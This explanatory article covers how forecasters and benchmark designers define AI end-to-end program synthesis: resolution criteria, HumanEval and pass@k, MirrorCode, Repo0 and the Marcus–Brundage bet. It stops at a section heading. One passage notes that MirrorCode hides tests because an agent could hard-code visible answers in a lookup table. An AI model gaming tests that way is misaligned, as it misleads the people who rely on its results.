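# When does an AI write a whole program? Defining end-to-end software synthesis for forecasts and tests

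## What the threshold is for and how such questions work

End-to-end software synthesis means producing a complete, running program from a description of what it should do, without a person writing or repairing any code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, calls program synthesis a longstanding challenge and cites work by Simon from 1963 and by Manna and Waldinger from 1971. Forecasters have been asking when it will happen since at least the end of 2016, when the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question *When will programs write programs for us?*

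Writing a whole program is a useful threshold partly because a forecaster can check whether a named program runs, while "understanding software" offers no comparable test. The ability also matters economically, since firms pay engineers to do this work. *MirrorCode*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI on a benchmark of that name, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the model fell just short of finishing under the benchmark's own rule. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though nobody timed one doing the job. Even the low end of that estimate would cost a firm two weeks' pay, compared with $251 for the model.

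The threshold also matters to people who think about the pace of AI, because a system that could write any large program to order could write much of the code that companies use to train and test its successors. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. It also raises the writer's expectations for very large software tasks. He calls these guesses unstable and limits the software forecast to tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Much research is hard to check and needs new ideas, so reaching the threshold would be relevant to whether AI can build AI but would not settle it.

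Claims about AI and code easily go wrong when their terms aren't defined first. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI models would write 90% of code within six months. Six months later, he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at the company, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure was right for some teams but not for the company as a whole. Much of the disagreement is about whose code to count in the total, which the prediction did not specify.

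### From a vague claim to a settled question

Operationalising a claim of that kind means turning it into conditions that somebody can check. These conditions become the question's resolution criteria. On Metaculus, any user may propose a question, and moderators edit it before it opens. Forecasters then give a probability or, if the question asks "when", a distribution over dates, which they may revise until the question closes. Afterwards, the platform's administrators check what happened against the criteria and resolve the question as Yes, No, a number or a date. The platform then scores the forecasters. In a worked example from Metaculus, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster who predicted 80% throughout earns 70 points on one of the platform's scores, while another who joined on the second day and stayed at 20% loses 68.

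If these two agreed about everything except how to read the question, one of them lost 68 points over the meaning of a word. For this reason, Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text whenever they can, even if the background section suggests something else.

Such a contract must be worded precisely. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, consider edge cases in advance and say what happens if the chosen data source disappears. It also recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant, given the question, say definitively whether the event happened? "Will AI be able to write whole programs?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which AI, how large a program, and who helped. Metaculus also rejects any question that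 would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. Nobody can vet 10,000 lines of code in 15 minutes, so a question about large programs has to rely on tests that somebody else has run, or on a judge with more time. Metaculus names such judges, called resolution councils, for its most important questions.

Sometimes administrators cannot determine an answer from a question's criteria and the available facts, so they close it without a score. Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two labels for this. A question resolves as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but the criteria don't determine an answer. In June 2024, it annulled LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working...* (2023), a question about programs of at least 50,000 lines,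 for this reason.

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil of the research organisation Rethink Priorities distinguishes two ways the wording of a question can fail. The first is ambiguity. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered (one candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away), so an arbiter had to decide, and was still unsure afterwards whether the decision was right. The second is misalignment, where the criteria are clear but don't capture what the question was meant to be about. Traders once bet on a North Korean missile launch under a contract that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile,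 but the market resolved No because the Department declined to comment.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observes that the more precisely a writer specifies the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to diverge from the headline that interested people in the first place. When no exact wording seems to capture the intent, Gil suggests leaving some discretion to an arbiter whom both sides trust. Questions about AI programmers risk both ambiguity and this divergence. People can disagree about what counts as "a working program", while "a program that passes these 400 tests" is clear but may describe something that nobody would want to use.

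*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often carefully written questions still have to be annulled. An AI model with web access drafts a few rough questions from a news article or company report, and a second step rewrites each draft with criteria precise enough to resolve it. Separate checkers then grade each question for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, and only those with top marks are kept. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after this screening and the removal of duplicates. Once the questions had come due, an experienced forecaster resolved a random 100 of them by hand and found 3 that should be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

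The comparison makes the machines look better than the evidence warrants. With only three cases, the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Problems with the questions also had at most about three months to emerge, whereas Metaculus hosts questions that run for decades and warns that questions are harder to word well the further they extend into the future. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions for Bosse and colleagues rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

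The three questions failed because data were missing. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two did not publish the figure. Bosse and colleagues also found that some of the hardest questions to settle required somebody to verify that a little-reported event had *not* happened. A question on whether any AI can write a certain program by a certain date is of this kind whenever the answer is no. A lack of reports may mean that the models cannot do it, or that nobody has paid for the attempt.

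A question can instead be tied to a benchmark, whose makers run the attempts and publish a score. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions on AI that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (some of the others still had years to run). Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Prieto finds this consistent with AI advancing quickly on well-defined tests while its effects in the world lag behind, though he doubts that some of the other measures had much to do with AI at all. If AI's effects do lag in this way, a correct date for a benchmark score could still be too early for what the score stands for.

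### The vocabulary, on a small program

The Unix command `cal`, which prints a calendar, is a simple example for defining the terms needed to discuss AI programmers. A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer can run. `cal` takes at most two numbers and prints text. With no numbers, it prints the current month; with a year, it prints all twelve months of that year; and with a month and a year, it prints that month. These rules come from The Open Group's *cal*, the command's entry in a standard for Unix-like systems. The entry is a *specification*, which is anything that shows a programmer or a model how the program should behave. A specification can also be a manual, a set of tests, or a finished program that the model may run and imitate.

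Even a page-long specification can be hard to implement correctly. The Open Group's specification for `cal` requires the Julian calendar up to 2 September 1752 and the Gregorian calendar from 14 September, so a correct September 1752 jumps from the 2nd to the 14th. It leaves the layout of the output unspecified. Earlier versions of the specification also required `cal 2000` to print the current month as it fell in the year 2000. No known version of the program had ever done this, so a model that followed the text exactly would have written a program that behaved differently from all of them. The Open Group later changed the text to match the programs.

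The program is divided into *functions*, named pieces of code that each do one job. One might take a year and return whether it is a leap year; another might find the weekday on which a month begins. Chen and colleagues tested Codex mainly on single functions of about this size, each with a comment describing the job, whereas a calendar needs several functions and a plan for fitting them together. *Source code* is the text a programmer writes, and a *line of code* is one line of it. Line counts differ because people disagree about whether to include blank lines, comments, tests, files generated by other programs, and bundled libraries (ready-made code that a program uses). A *repository* stores a project's source code, tests, documentation and history of changes.

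A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write the calendar program, run it, see that the output wrongly gives September 1752 thirty days, and correct the code.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI developed the MirrorCode benchmark with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Each task is to rebuild an existing program that people operate by typing commands. The agent gets documentation and example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times, but it has no access to the original source code or the internet. In *Import AI 466* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes MirrorCode's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

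Each test in MirrorCode pairs an input with the original program's output for it. An agent that had all the tests could write a program that looks up the right answers in a table and does no calendar arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore withholds *hidden tests*, on average 34% of the total, from the agent while it works. A table copied from the visible tests might print February 2024 correctly but would fail on a February that was not among them. The output must match character for character, so a version of `cal` that calculated dates correctly and satisfied The Open Group's text would also fail if its layout differed from the original program's, even though the text leaves the layout open.

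### The threshold in one sentence

With these terms the threshold fits into a sentence of seven clauses:

> An AI system meets the threshold if (1) it starts from a specification, (2) no person writes or repairs code between the specification and the finished program, (3) it produces a complete program whose structure it chose itself, (4) the program works, (5) the program reaches a stated size, (6) the system did not copy the program, and (7) the program consists of readable code, not a trained network used in place of code.

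Much of this comes from forecasters' attempts to define the threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still not reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, and he ruled out gluing existing libraries together. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, is based on his prediction but drops "bug-free" as untestable. Another Manifold question, *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*, asked about a sophisticated program of at least 2,000 lines and required the AI to write all of it without human intervention. One bettor thought AI could probably do this already if given many attempts, but another replied that many attempts would almost certainly break the rule against human intervention.

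Most of the clauses are hard to apply even to a calendar program. If a person types "you have forgotten 1752" while the agent is working, that could be forbidden help or a late piece of specification. Python comes with a calendar module, so a few lines that call it would print any month after September 1752 correctly, but the model would have written hardly any of the program. The agent may have seen the source code of `cal` in its training data and reproduce it from memory. Somebody could also train a network on old calendars until it drew the right page for any month, but nobody could then read off how it handles leap years. An ordinary calendar program is too small to meet the size clause, but a model could pad one with 10,000 lines of stored dates. The discussion below takes the clauses one at a time, starting with the complete program, because a model that only fills in functions for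 somebody else's design fails that clause and the others don't need checking.

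## Completing a function from a comment versus writing a whole program

Codex, the model that OpenAI presented in July 2021, is a clear example of comment-driven completion. A programmer types a function's *signature*, the line with its name and inputs, and below it a *docstring*, a comment describing the job in ordinary language. The model writes the rest. For a calendar program like `cal`, the programmer might type this:

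```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    """Return True if year is a leap year. Up to 1752, every
    fourth year is one. After 1752, a year divisible by 100
    is one only if it is also divisible by 400."""
```

A correct completion would be:

```python
    if year <= 1752:
        return year % 4 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

By this point the person has decided that the calendar needs a leap-year function, that the function takes a number and returns True or False, and which other parts of the program will call it. The model only works out how to compute the answer. OpenAI (2021) described Codex as a system that "translates natural language to code". That description is fair, because a translator also starts from a text someone else wrote.

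Chen and colleagues built Codex by further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The models had up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

### HumanEval and pass@k

To test the model, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems roughly as hard as those in a simple job interview. Each has a signature, a docstring, a correct body that the model doesn't see, and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already has solutions to many published ones. For example, more than ten public repositories contain solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

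A completion counts as correct if it passes the tests, no matter how much it differs from the reference solution. Earlier researchers had often scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly because wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

HumanEval also limited Codex to one function at a time. Codex would otherwise have kept writing functions after the one requested, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output as soon as a new line began with a function, a class, a comment, an `if` or a `print`. The test therefore could not measure how Codex would have done on a program of several functions.

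Codex can produce a different answer each time, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. One could generate exactly k attempts per problem and count the problems solved, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (they used 200), count the c attempts that pass, and calculate for each problem

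> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. The reported score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and three of them pick two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Calculating it from the 40% success rate as 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 gives 0.64, which is too low because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice. When more attempts are drawn, the score can be high even if few attempts pass. For example, a problem on which 2 of 200 attempts pass contributes 1% to pass@1 and 75% to pass@100.

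The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none, and GPT-J, an openly available model whose training data included some code, solved between 11% and 12%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved a little over 70% (the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper gives 70.2% and its results table 72.3%). Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

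The scores for 100 attempts assume that there is a way to pick out a correct answer. HumanEval's tests provide one, but a programmer who has just typed a docstring usually has no tests. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a short piece of text). Codex-S then solved 44.5% of the problems, about 7 points more than with a single attempt, compared with a gain of 40 points when the tests were used to choose. If a person reads the hundred attempts and picks one, that person is doing some of the debugging, which the threshold's second clause forbids.

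These scores are now out of date. OpenAI deprecated the original Codex models in March 2023 and in May 2025 reused the name for an agent that works on software tasks in the cloud. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still lists HumanEval, but as an example of the isolated tasks that newer benchmarks should go beyond. HumanEval's 164 interview-style functions can also reveal little about a model like the one that rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for Epoch AI.

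### Longer descriptions and small whole programs

Chen and colleagues tested how Codex's performance changed as task descriptions grew longer. They took 13 simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and generated docstrings that chained several of them together. Only the number of operations made one problem harder than another. Each added operation reduced the share of correct answers by a factor of roughly two to three.

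If a model succeeds half the time on a chain of two operations and each additional operation halves its success rate, it will get a chain of seven right less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues say people are different, because a programmer who can chain two of these operations should be able to chain any number.

Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. One docstring specified adding 3 to `y`, subtracting 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returning the product of all four numbers. Codex added 3 to `y` and subtracted 4 from `x`, but it left `w` unchanged and returned only the product of `w` and `z`, though each line was reasonable Python. Chen and colleagues also report that Codex sometimes called functions that did not exist, and that it performed worse as specifications became longer or described a whole system.

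That rate of decline does not apply to current models. Codex wrote each answer in one go without running it, whereas an agent can correct its own mistakes. A model whose success still halved with every step could not have rebuilt nearly all of a large toolkit. But the experiment did show that, for the models of 2021, writing correct pieces and combining them correctly were separate abilities.

Codex did write some complete programs. Chen and colleagues also tested it on APPS, a collection of coding problems, most of which require a full program that reads input and prints output. They gave Codex each problem with one example of the expected format. With one attempt per problem, it solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level problems. With 1,000 attempts, it solved 25% and 3%.

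APPS also allows attempts to be filtered automatically. Each problem comes with three examples of input and output, so a computer can discard any attempt that gets these wrong. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 attempts per problem and drew one from those that passed, Codex solved 23% of the introductory problems, nearly as many as when a problem counted as solved if any of the 1,000 attempts was correct. The examples are part of the problem statement, so this selection uses only the specification.

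### The Metaculus question that resolved in July 2021

Metaculus opened the question *When will programs write programs for us?* on 31 December 2016, and 170 people forecast on it before it closed on 1 January 2020. Their combined forecast had a median of 16 November 2026, with the middle half of the probability between 27 March 2023 and 28 July 2032, according to Metaculus. The question resolved as 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median. The combined forecast had given less than a one-in-four chance of a date that early or earlier.

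Forecasting closed 18 months before the resolution date, so the forecasters could not react to the progress of language models in that time. It also closed four months before Chen and colleagues collected the code they trained Codex on.

A search found neither the question's resolution criteria nor a comment explaining the resolution. The question's title is too vague to substitute for either.

Nothing on the question's page links Codex to the resolution, but it is the obvious candidate for the event that settled the question, because the Codex paper dates from the same month. The event cannot have been OpenAI's announcement that outside developers could use an improved Codex, which came on 10 August, a month after the date in the resolution.

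Apart from the wording, there is a case that Codex met the threshold as the seven clauses define it, starting with the specification. Program synthesis researchers used to specify programs with logical constraints or input-output examples, but *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* points out that a short description in ordinary language can be enough for a language model. A docstring is such a description, and Codex turned it into readable code that passed tests. On APPS, it sometimes wrote a complete program whose structure it had chosen itself. If a definition requires only that an AI *ever* produce a working program from a description, a 4% success rate is enough.

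The main objections to counting Codex concern the size of its programs and who designed them. On HumanEval, a person had designed everything outside the function body. The APPS programs were whole, but they were answers to exercises, far from anything a firm would pay a team to build. Codex was also unreliable, and Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had completed one introductory course to solve more problems than it could. Under the seven clauses the objectors are right, because the fifth requires a stated size and no plausible minimum would admit a contest answer. Without a size clause, Codex would have met the definition.

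The accuracy of the 170 forecasters also depends on the missing text. If single functions could meet the criteria, the forecasters predicted far too late a date. If the criteria required a large program that an AI had built alone, the question resolved too early, and the median forecast of November 2026 looks rather good, given the MirrorCode results that Epoch AI reported before that date. Anyone who cites this question as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI would need to know which criteria applied.

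### Who divides the work and who puts it together

A programmer writing `cal` has to *decompose* the job, or divide it into parts. One sensible plan is to write a function that prints a single month and another that calls it twelve times to print a year. This works until somebody wants the months side by side, three to a row, because the month function prints all of January to the screen before February begins. It should have returned its lines as text for another function to arrange. Testing the month function alone wouldn't expose the problem, because it prints each month correctly.

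The parts also need *interfaces*, agreements about what each one takes in and returns. Suppose the function that finds the first weekday of a month numbers the days starting with Sunday as 0, while the function that draws the month starts with Monday as 0. Each can pass its own tests, but every date in the calendar will appear under the wrong day. If a person wrote the signatures and docstrings, they already chose the numbering, and the model only has to follow it. A model that writes the whole program has to choose a convention itself and follow it in every file.

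Somebody then has to integrate the parts, run the result and find out why it fails. In comment-driven completion the person does this, accepting or rejecting each function and noticing that September 1752 has come out wrong. Good scores on single functions are weak evidence that a model can do this work. If a program needs 20 functions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An agent that debugs its own work can do much better than 36%, but HumanEval doesn't test debugging.

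Peng and colleagues had coding agents build complete web services from written requirements, which provides some evidence on where whole projects go wrong. The agents used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Some systems produced services that always started, but the best score for working Python services was below 24%. Of the 277 serious defects that Peng and colleagues classified, half were inconsistencies between files, like the weekday numbering fault. Another 26% were problems with the overall design, and 24% concerned dependencies, the outside libraries a program relies on.

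The classification has no category for an ordinary mistake inside one function, so those shares show which problems of design and integration were most common in these projects, but they can't show that such problems outnumber simple errors of logic. The mix also varied by programming language. Inconsistency between files accounted for 63% of the defects in Python, while dependencies were the largest group in Java, at 45%.

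Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) focus on decomposition in *Repo0*. They argue that most coding systems work on projects whose design already exists, which doesn't test whether the model could have produced the design. Their system, Repo0, starts from a requirements document. A language model breaks the requirements into small units and notes which belong together. It then proposes components, which will become the program's modules, and assigns units to each.

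Repo0 next checks the division with two measures. One is *cohesion*, the number of related pairs among a component's units divided by the number of possible pairs. For example, a calendar component might have four units: leap years, month lengths, reading the user's input and reporting bad input. Leap years are related to month lengths, and reading input is related to reporting bad input, so two of the six possible pairs are related and the cohesion is 0.33. If a component's cohesion is below a set threshold and the component is large enough, Repo0 splits it. Splitting the calendar component into one for dates and one for input gives each a cohesion of 1.

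The other measure, *coupling*, detects duplication. It is the number of units two components share, divided by the number of distinct units they cover together. If one component covers leap years, month lengths and weekdays, and another covers month lengths, weekdays and page layout, they share two units out of four, so their coupling is 0.5. Repo0 considers merging components that are heavily coupled and whose units are sufficiently related, and a language model makes the final decision. The process stops when a full round finds nothing to split or merge.

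Chen, Teng and colleagues tested Repo0 on six Python projects with two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. It passed up to 30 percentage points more of the tests than the strongest earlier system, which plans a project once and then builds it. They also let the language model split and merge components freely, without the two measures. The model tended to cut the project into too many pieces, and the resulting code worked less well. So these two models were better at writing the parts of a program than at deciding what the parts should be. Neither was among the strongest of its time, and a better model might need less guidance.

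Chen, Teng and colleagues say that a design can't be settled in advance, because writing the code reveals which parts belong together. Their system, Repo0, has a more careful planning stage than its rivals, but it still does all its splitting and merging before it writes any code, and afterwards makes only local repairs.

Repo0 also raises a question about the threshold's third clause, which requires the AI system to choose the structure itself, because people wrote the rules for splitting and merging. But they wrote one set of rules for all projects and didn't decide how any particular program should be divided. It seems reasonable to treat such rules as part of the AI system, like the loop that lets an agent run its own code. A person who adjusted the rules' cutoffs for each project until the design looked right would be doing the design.

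### How much structure the model receives

Some tasks fall between writing a single function and writing a whole program because they supply part of the design and leave the rest to the model. Peng and colleagues sort benchmarks by the unit of code the model must write. The unit is a function in HumanEval, a class (a group of functions that work on the same data) in ClassEval, and a full repository in NL2Repo-Bench and their own RepoGenesis. Chen, Teng and colleagues look instead at how much of the design the model receives, and they test Repo0 on the RepoCraft benchmark. The table combines the two approaches and shows what each level would involve for a calendar program.

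| What the model receives | For a calendar program | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A signature and a comment | `is_leap_year(year)` and the rule for leap years | HumanEval |
| A description of one class | A `Month` class, with functions that share a month and a year | ClassEval |
| A repository skeleton | Every file, with all signatures in place and the bodies empty | The coding stage of Repo0 |
| A layout of the project | A list of the files and what each is for | NL2Repo-Bench |
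| The outer interface only | What users may type and what the program should print | RepoGenesis |
| Requirements only | An account of what a calendar program should offer | RepoCraft |

The skeleton level occurs as a step within Repo0. For each component, the system first generates a file that other code can import, whose public functions are named but empty. It then writes tests, and finally fills in the function bodies. Because Repo0 made the skeleton, the design counts as its work. If a person gave the same skeleton to a model, the model would again be completing functions, though many more of them.

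NL2Repo-Bench is hard to assign to one of these levels. Peng and colleagues list it, like their own benchmark, as going from ordinary language to a full repository. Chen, Teng and colleagues object that its input includes a "golden repository architecture", a correct design for the project, which lets the model skip the design stage. Both descriptions can be true, because the model does write every file. But a model that follows a design from the benchmark's makers does not meet the third clause, however much code it writes, because it has not chosen the structure.

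In RepoGenesis, the model receives a README, the introductory document of a software project, and must produce all the code and configuration for a web service. The README lists the service's *endpoints*, the addresses to which other programs send requests, and the form of each request and reply. People still design this external interface, but the model designs the code behind it. Anyone who wants automatic tests has to specify the interface, because the tests need addresses to send requests to. The standard for `cal` similarly specifies which numbers a user may type.

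However, an outer interface can reveal much of the design. The README for one of the services, which schedules courses, specifies 45 endpoints. That list already divides the job into 45 operations, and a model could complete much of the program by writing one function for each. A service with three endpoints leaves much more of the design to the model.

RepoCraft gives the model the least to work from. Its six tasks correspond to well-known Python projects under invented names, such as "HttpEasy" for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages. Repo0 receives the requirements in ordinary language and has to work out everything else. But if nobody tells the model what to call its functions, a test that calls `get` will fail on a library that does the same job under the name `fetch`. The tester then has to adapt the tests to the program, and a person or an automated judge has to decide whether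 the adaptation is fair.

Under the third clause, a specification should be allowed to describe the program's outer interface, meaning how it looks to users and to other programs, but not the project's layout. If it lists the internal files, classes or functions, a person has done part of the work that the clause assigns to the AI. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a model fixes reported faults in existing projects, doesn't belong on this scale because the program is complete before the model starts.

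These levels don't indicate how large the program is. A solution to an APPS problem belongs near the bottom of the table because the model gets only a problem and a format for input and output, yet the whole program may fit on one screen. RepoCraft's projects range from 2,793 lines for `requests` to 218,924 for `sympy`, an algebra library, though the model gets the same kind of input for both. A forecaster asking about large programs has to state the size separately.

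## Forecasting questions that set a number of lines

Several forecasters have specified a program size of 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 lines. Gary Marcus chose 10,000 lines in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter of 31 May 2022. Musk had just said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and reliable as human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong.

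Marcus made the bet practical by listing five tasks that AI would not be able to do in 2029. He adapted them from a text that he and Ernest Davis, his co-author on *Rebooting AI*, had written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. They were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a large program, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them.

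Marcus's programming task required AI to reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, either from a written description or through conversation with a non-expert user. He added the rule against gluing libraries together in brackets. Someone who can't program can say what the program should do but can't repair it, so specifying a non-expert limited human help without an explicit rule. Marcus did not say how many programs an AI would have to write to count as reliable, or who would look for the bugs.

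Musk did not take the bet. After Vivek Wadhwa and others matched the first stake, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. By 7 June Marcus still had no answer. Two years later Marcus left the programming task unchanged but added a requirement that a single system manage three of the tasks, since three separate systems would not show that any of them was general.

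Within two weeks of the letter, Matthew Barnett had turned all five tasks into Metaculus questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022), a column on prediction markets, concluded from the first forecasts that Musk would probably win if he agreed to bet. The title of the programming question keeps "reliably", "bug-free" and the 10,000 lines, and sets the deadline at "before 2030". In the autumn of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave it a probability of 88% to 90%, compared with 27% for Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. By November 2025, the forecast for the programming question had reached 95%.

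Probably few of these forecasters took "bug-free" literally. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that people don't consistently write 10,000 lines without bugs either, and certainly not without testing. Commenters there discussed a more charitable reading, "no catastrophic bugs", though one called even that fuzzy. A forecaster who expects the charitable reading can reasonably say 95%, while one who expects the literal reading should say much less, so the forecast is partly a guess about how the person resolving the question will read "bug-free".

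### A human standard in place of "bug-free"

On Manifold, traders buy Yes or No shares with play money, and the price serves as the probability. The person who creates a market usually also decides how it resolves. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on Marcus's task, but the market's creator announced that he would judge it himself, in place of Marcus, and then rewrote most of the task.

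"In 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year, and he chose the end. He thought "bug-free" was silly and untestable, so the AI's program only needs to have no more bugs than a human programmer's version. If one version has many small bugs and the other a few serious ones, he will go by his own impression of which is better. He dropped the rule against gluing libraries together, so an AI may use libraries as much as ordinary programmers do. He didn't know what Marcus meant by the rule, and asked whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to what the processor runs.

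These changes were in place when the market opened, but traders evidently needed more detail, and on 16 September the author added three clarifications. First, he would accept a benchmark that treated the AI like a consultant hired for a project of about 10,000 lines, who can ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once. Second, it is enough if the AI can build typical things such as a website or a library of data structures, even if it can't write highly secure code or a compiler that produces efficient programs. Third, the AI needs to match the skill of a median programmer at a large technology company, so projects that only research-level programmers could do are excluded.

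Each of these clarifications made a Yes easier. Yet the market stood at 80% in July 2025, below the Metaculus question, which has the same deadline and stricter wording. If both crowds read their questions literally, they should have given the easier task the higher probability. The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap, because Metaculus was already at 88% or more nine months earlier. Perhaps Metaculus forecasters expect a lenient resolution. Manifold traders may also not want to tie up play money until 2030 for a gain of a few per cent, which would leave the price too low. Either explanation would make the gap between 80% and 95% weak evidence about AI.

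The same author ran Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* To resolve Yes, it required an AI that could do the work of a programmer just out of university: take a task from an email or a list of reported bugs, change the code, write tests, submit the result, and discuss it with managers. He resolved it No on 6 January 2026, when coding agents were already in wide use. That market was about working with colleagues on existing code, so it doesn't predict how he would judge a new program, but it suggests that he won't resolve a question Yes merely because AI has become useful to programmers.

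### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus eventually made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The sixth task is the 10,000-line program, worded exactly as in 2022, including the parenthetical about libraries.

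If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. However, both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

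A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide. They may consult anyone and take months, and they don't need to wait for a demonstration of each task. They are to ask whether the task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This helps because a lack of reports may only mean that nobody has paid for an attempt. But the judges may then have to decide what a system *could* have done, which is harder to establish than what it did.

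The million-dollar allowance is generous, at about 4,000 times the cost Epoch AI reported for the rebuilding of its 16,000-line toolkit. Ten person-weeks is long enough for an engineer to write a lot of code, so the judges would have to make sure that the effort went into preparing the AI system and not into the program. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to a task, but they rule out a system made only for that task and don't want ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks.

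They also amended two other tasks, which shows how they could have made this one more precise. Biographies and obituaries now have to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the mathematical proof challenge and discussed them with Davis, who had first framed it. In the revised version, "reliably" means that an AI succeeds on all 20 test papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. The programming task could similarly have required working programs from, say, 20 specifications written by people outside the bet. It sets no such threshold, so the judges must decide whether an AI that succeeds on 17 of 20 specifications is reliable.

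The bet is still running. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%, based on 54 forecasters. In November, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put Marcus at 85.5%. Marcus had also predicted that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, marked this correct and credited AI with perhaps one task, reading comprehension.

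Forecasters can favour Marcus without doubting that AI will be able to program. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of them ask for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI falls short on all three, he loses even if it writes flawless programs of any length. In January 2025, when Brundage's chances stood at 17%, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but the prize-winning tasks probably explain much of it.

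### A list of features for 2,000 lines

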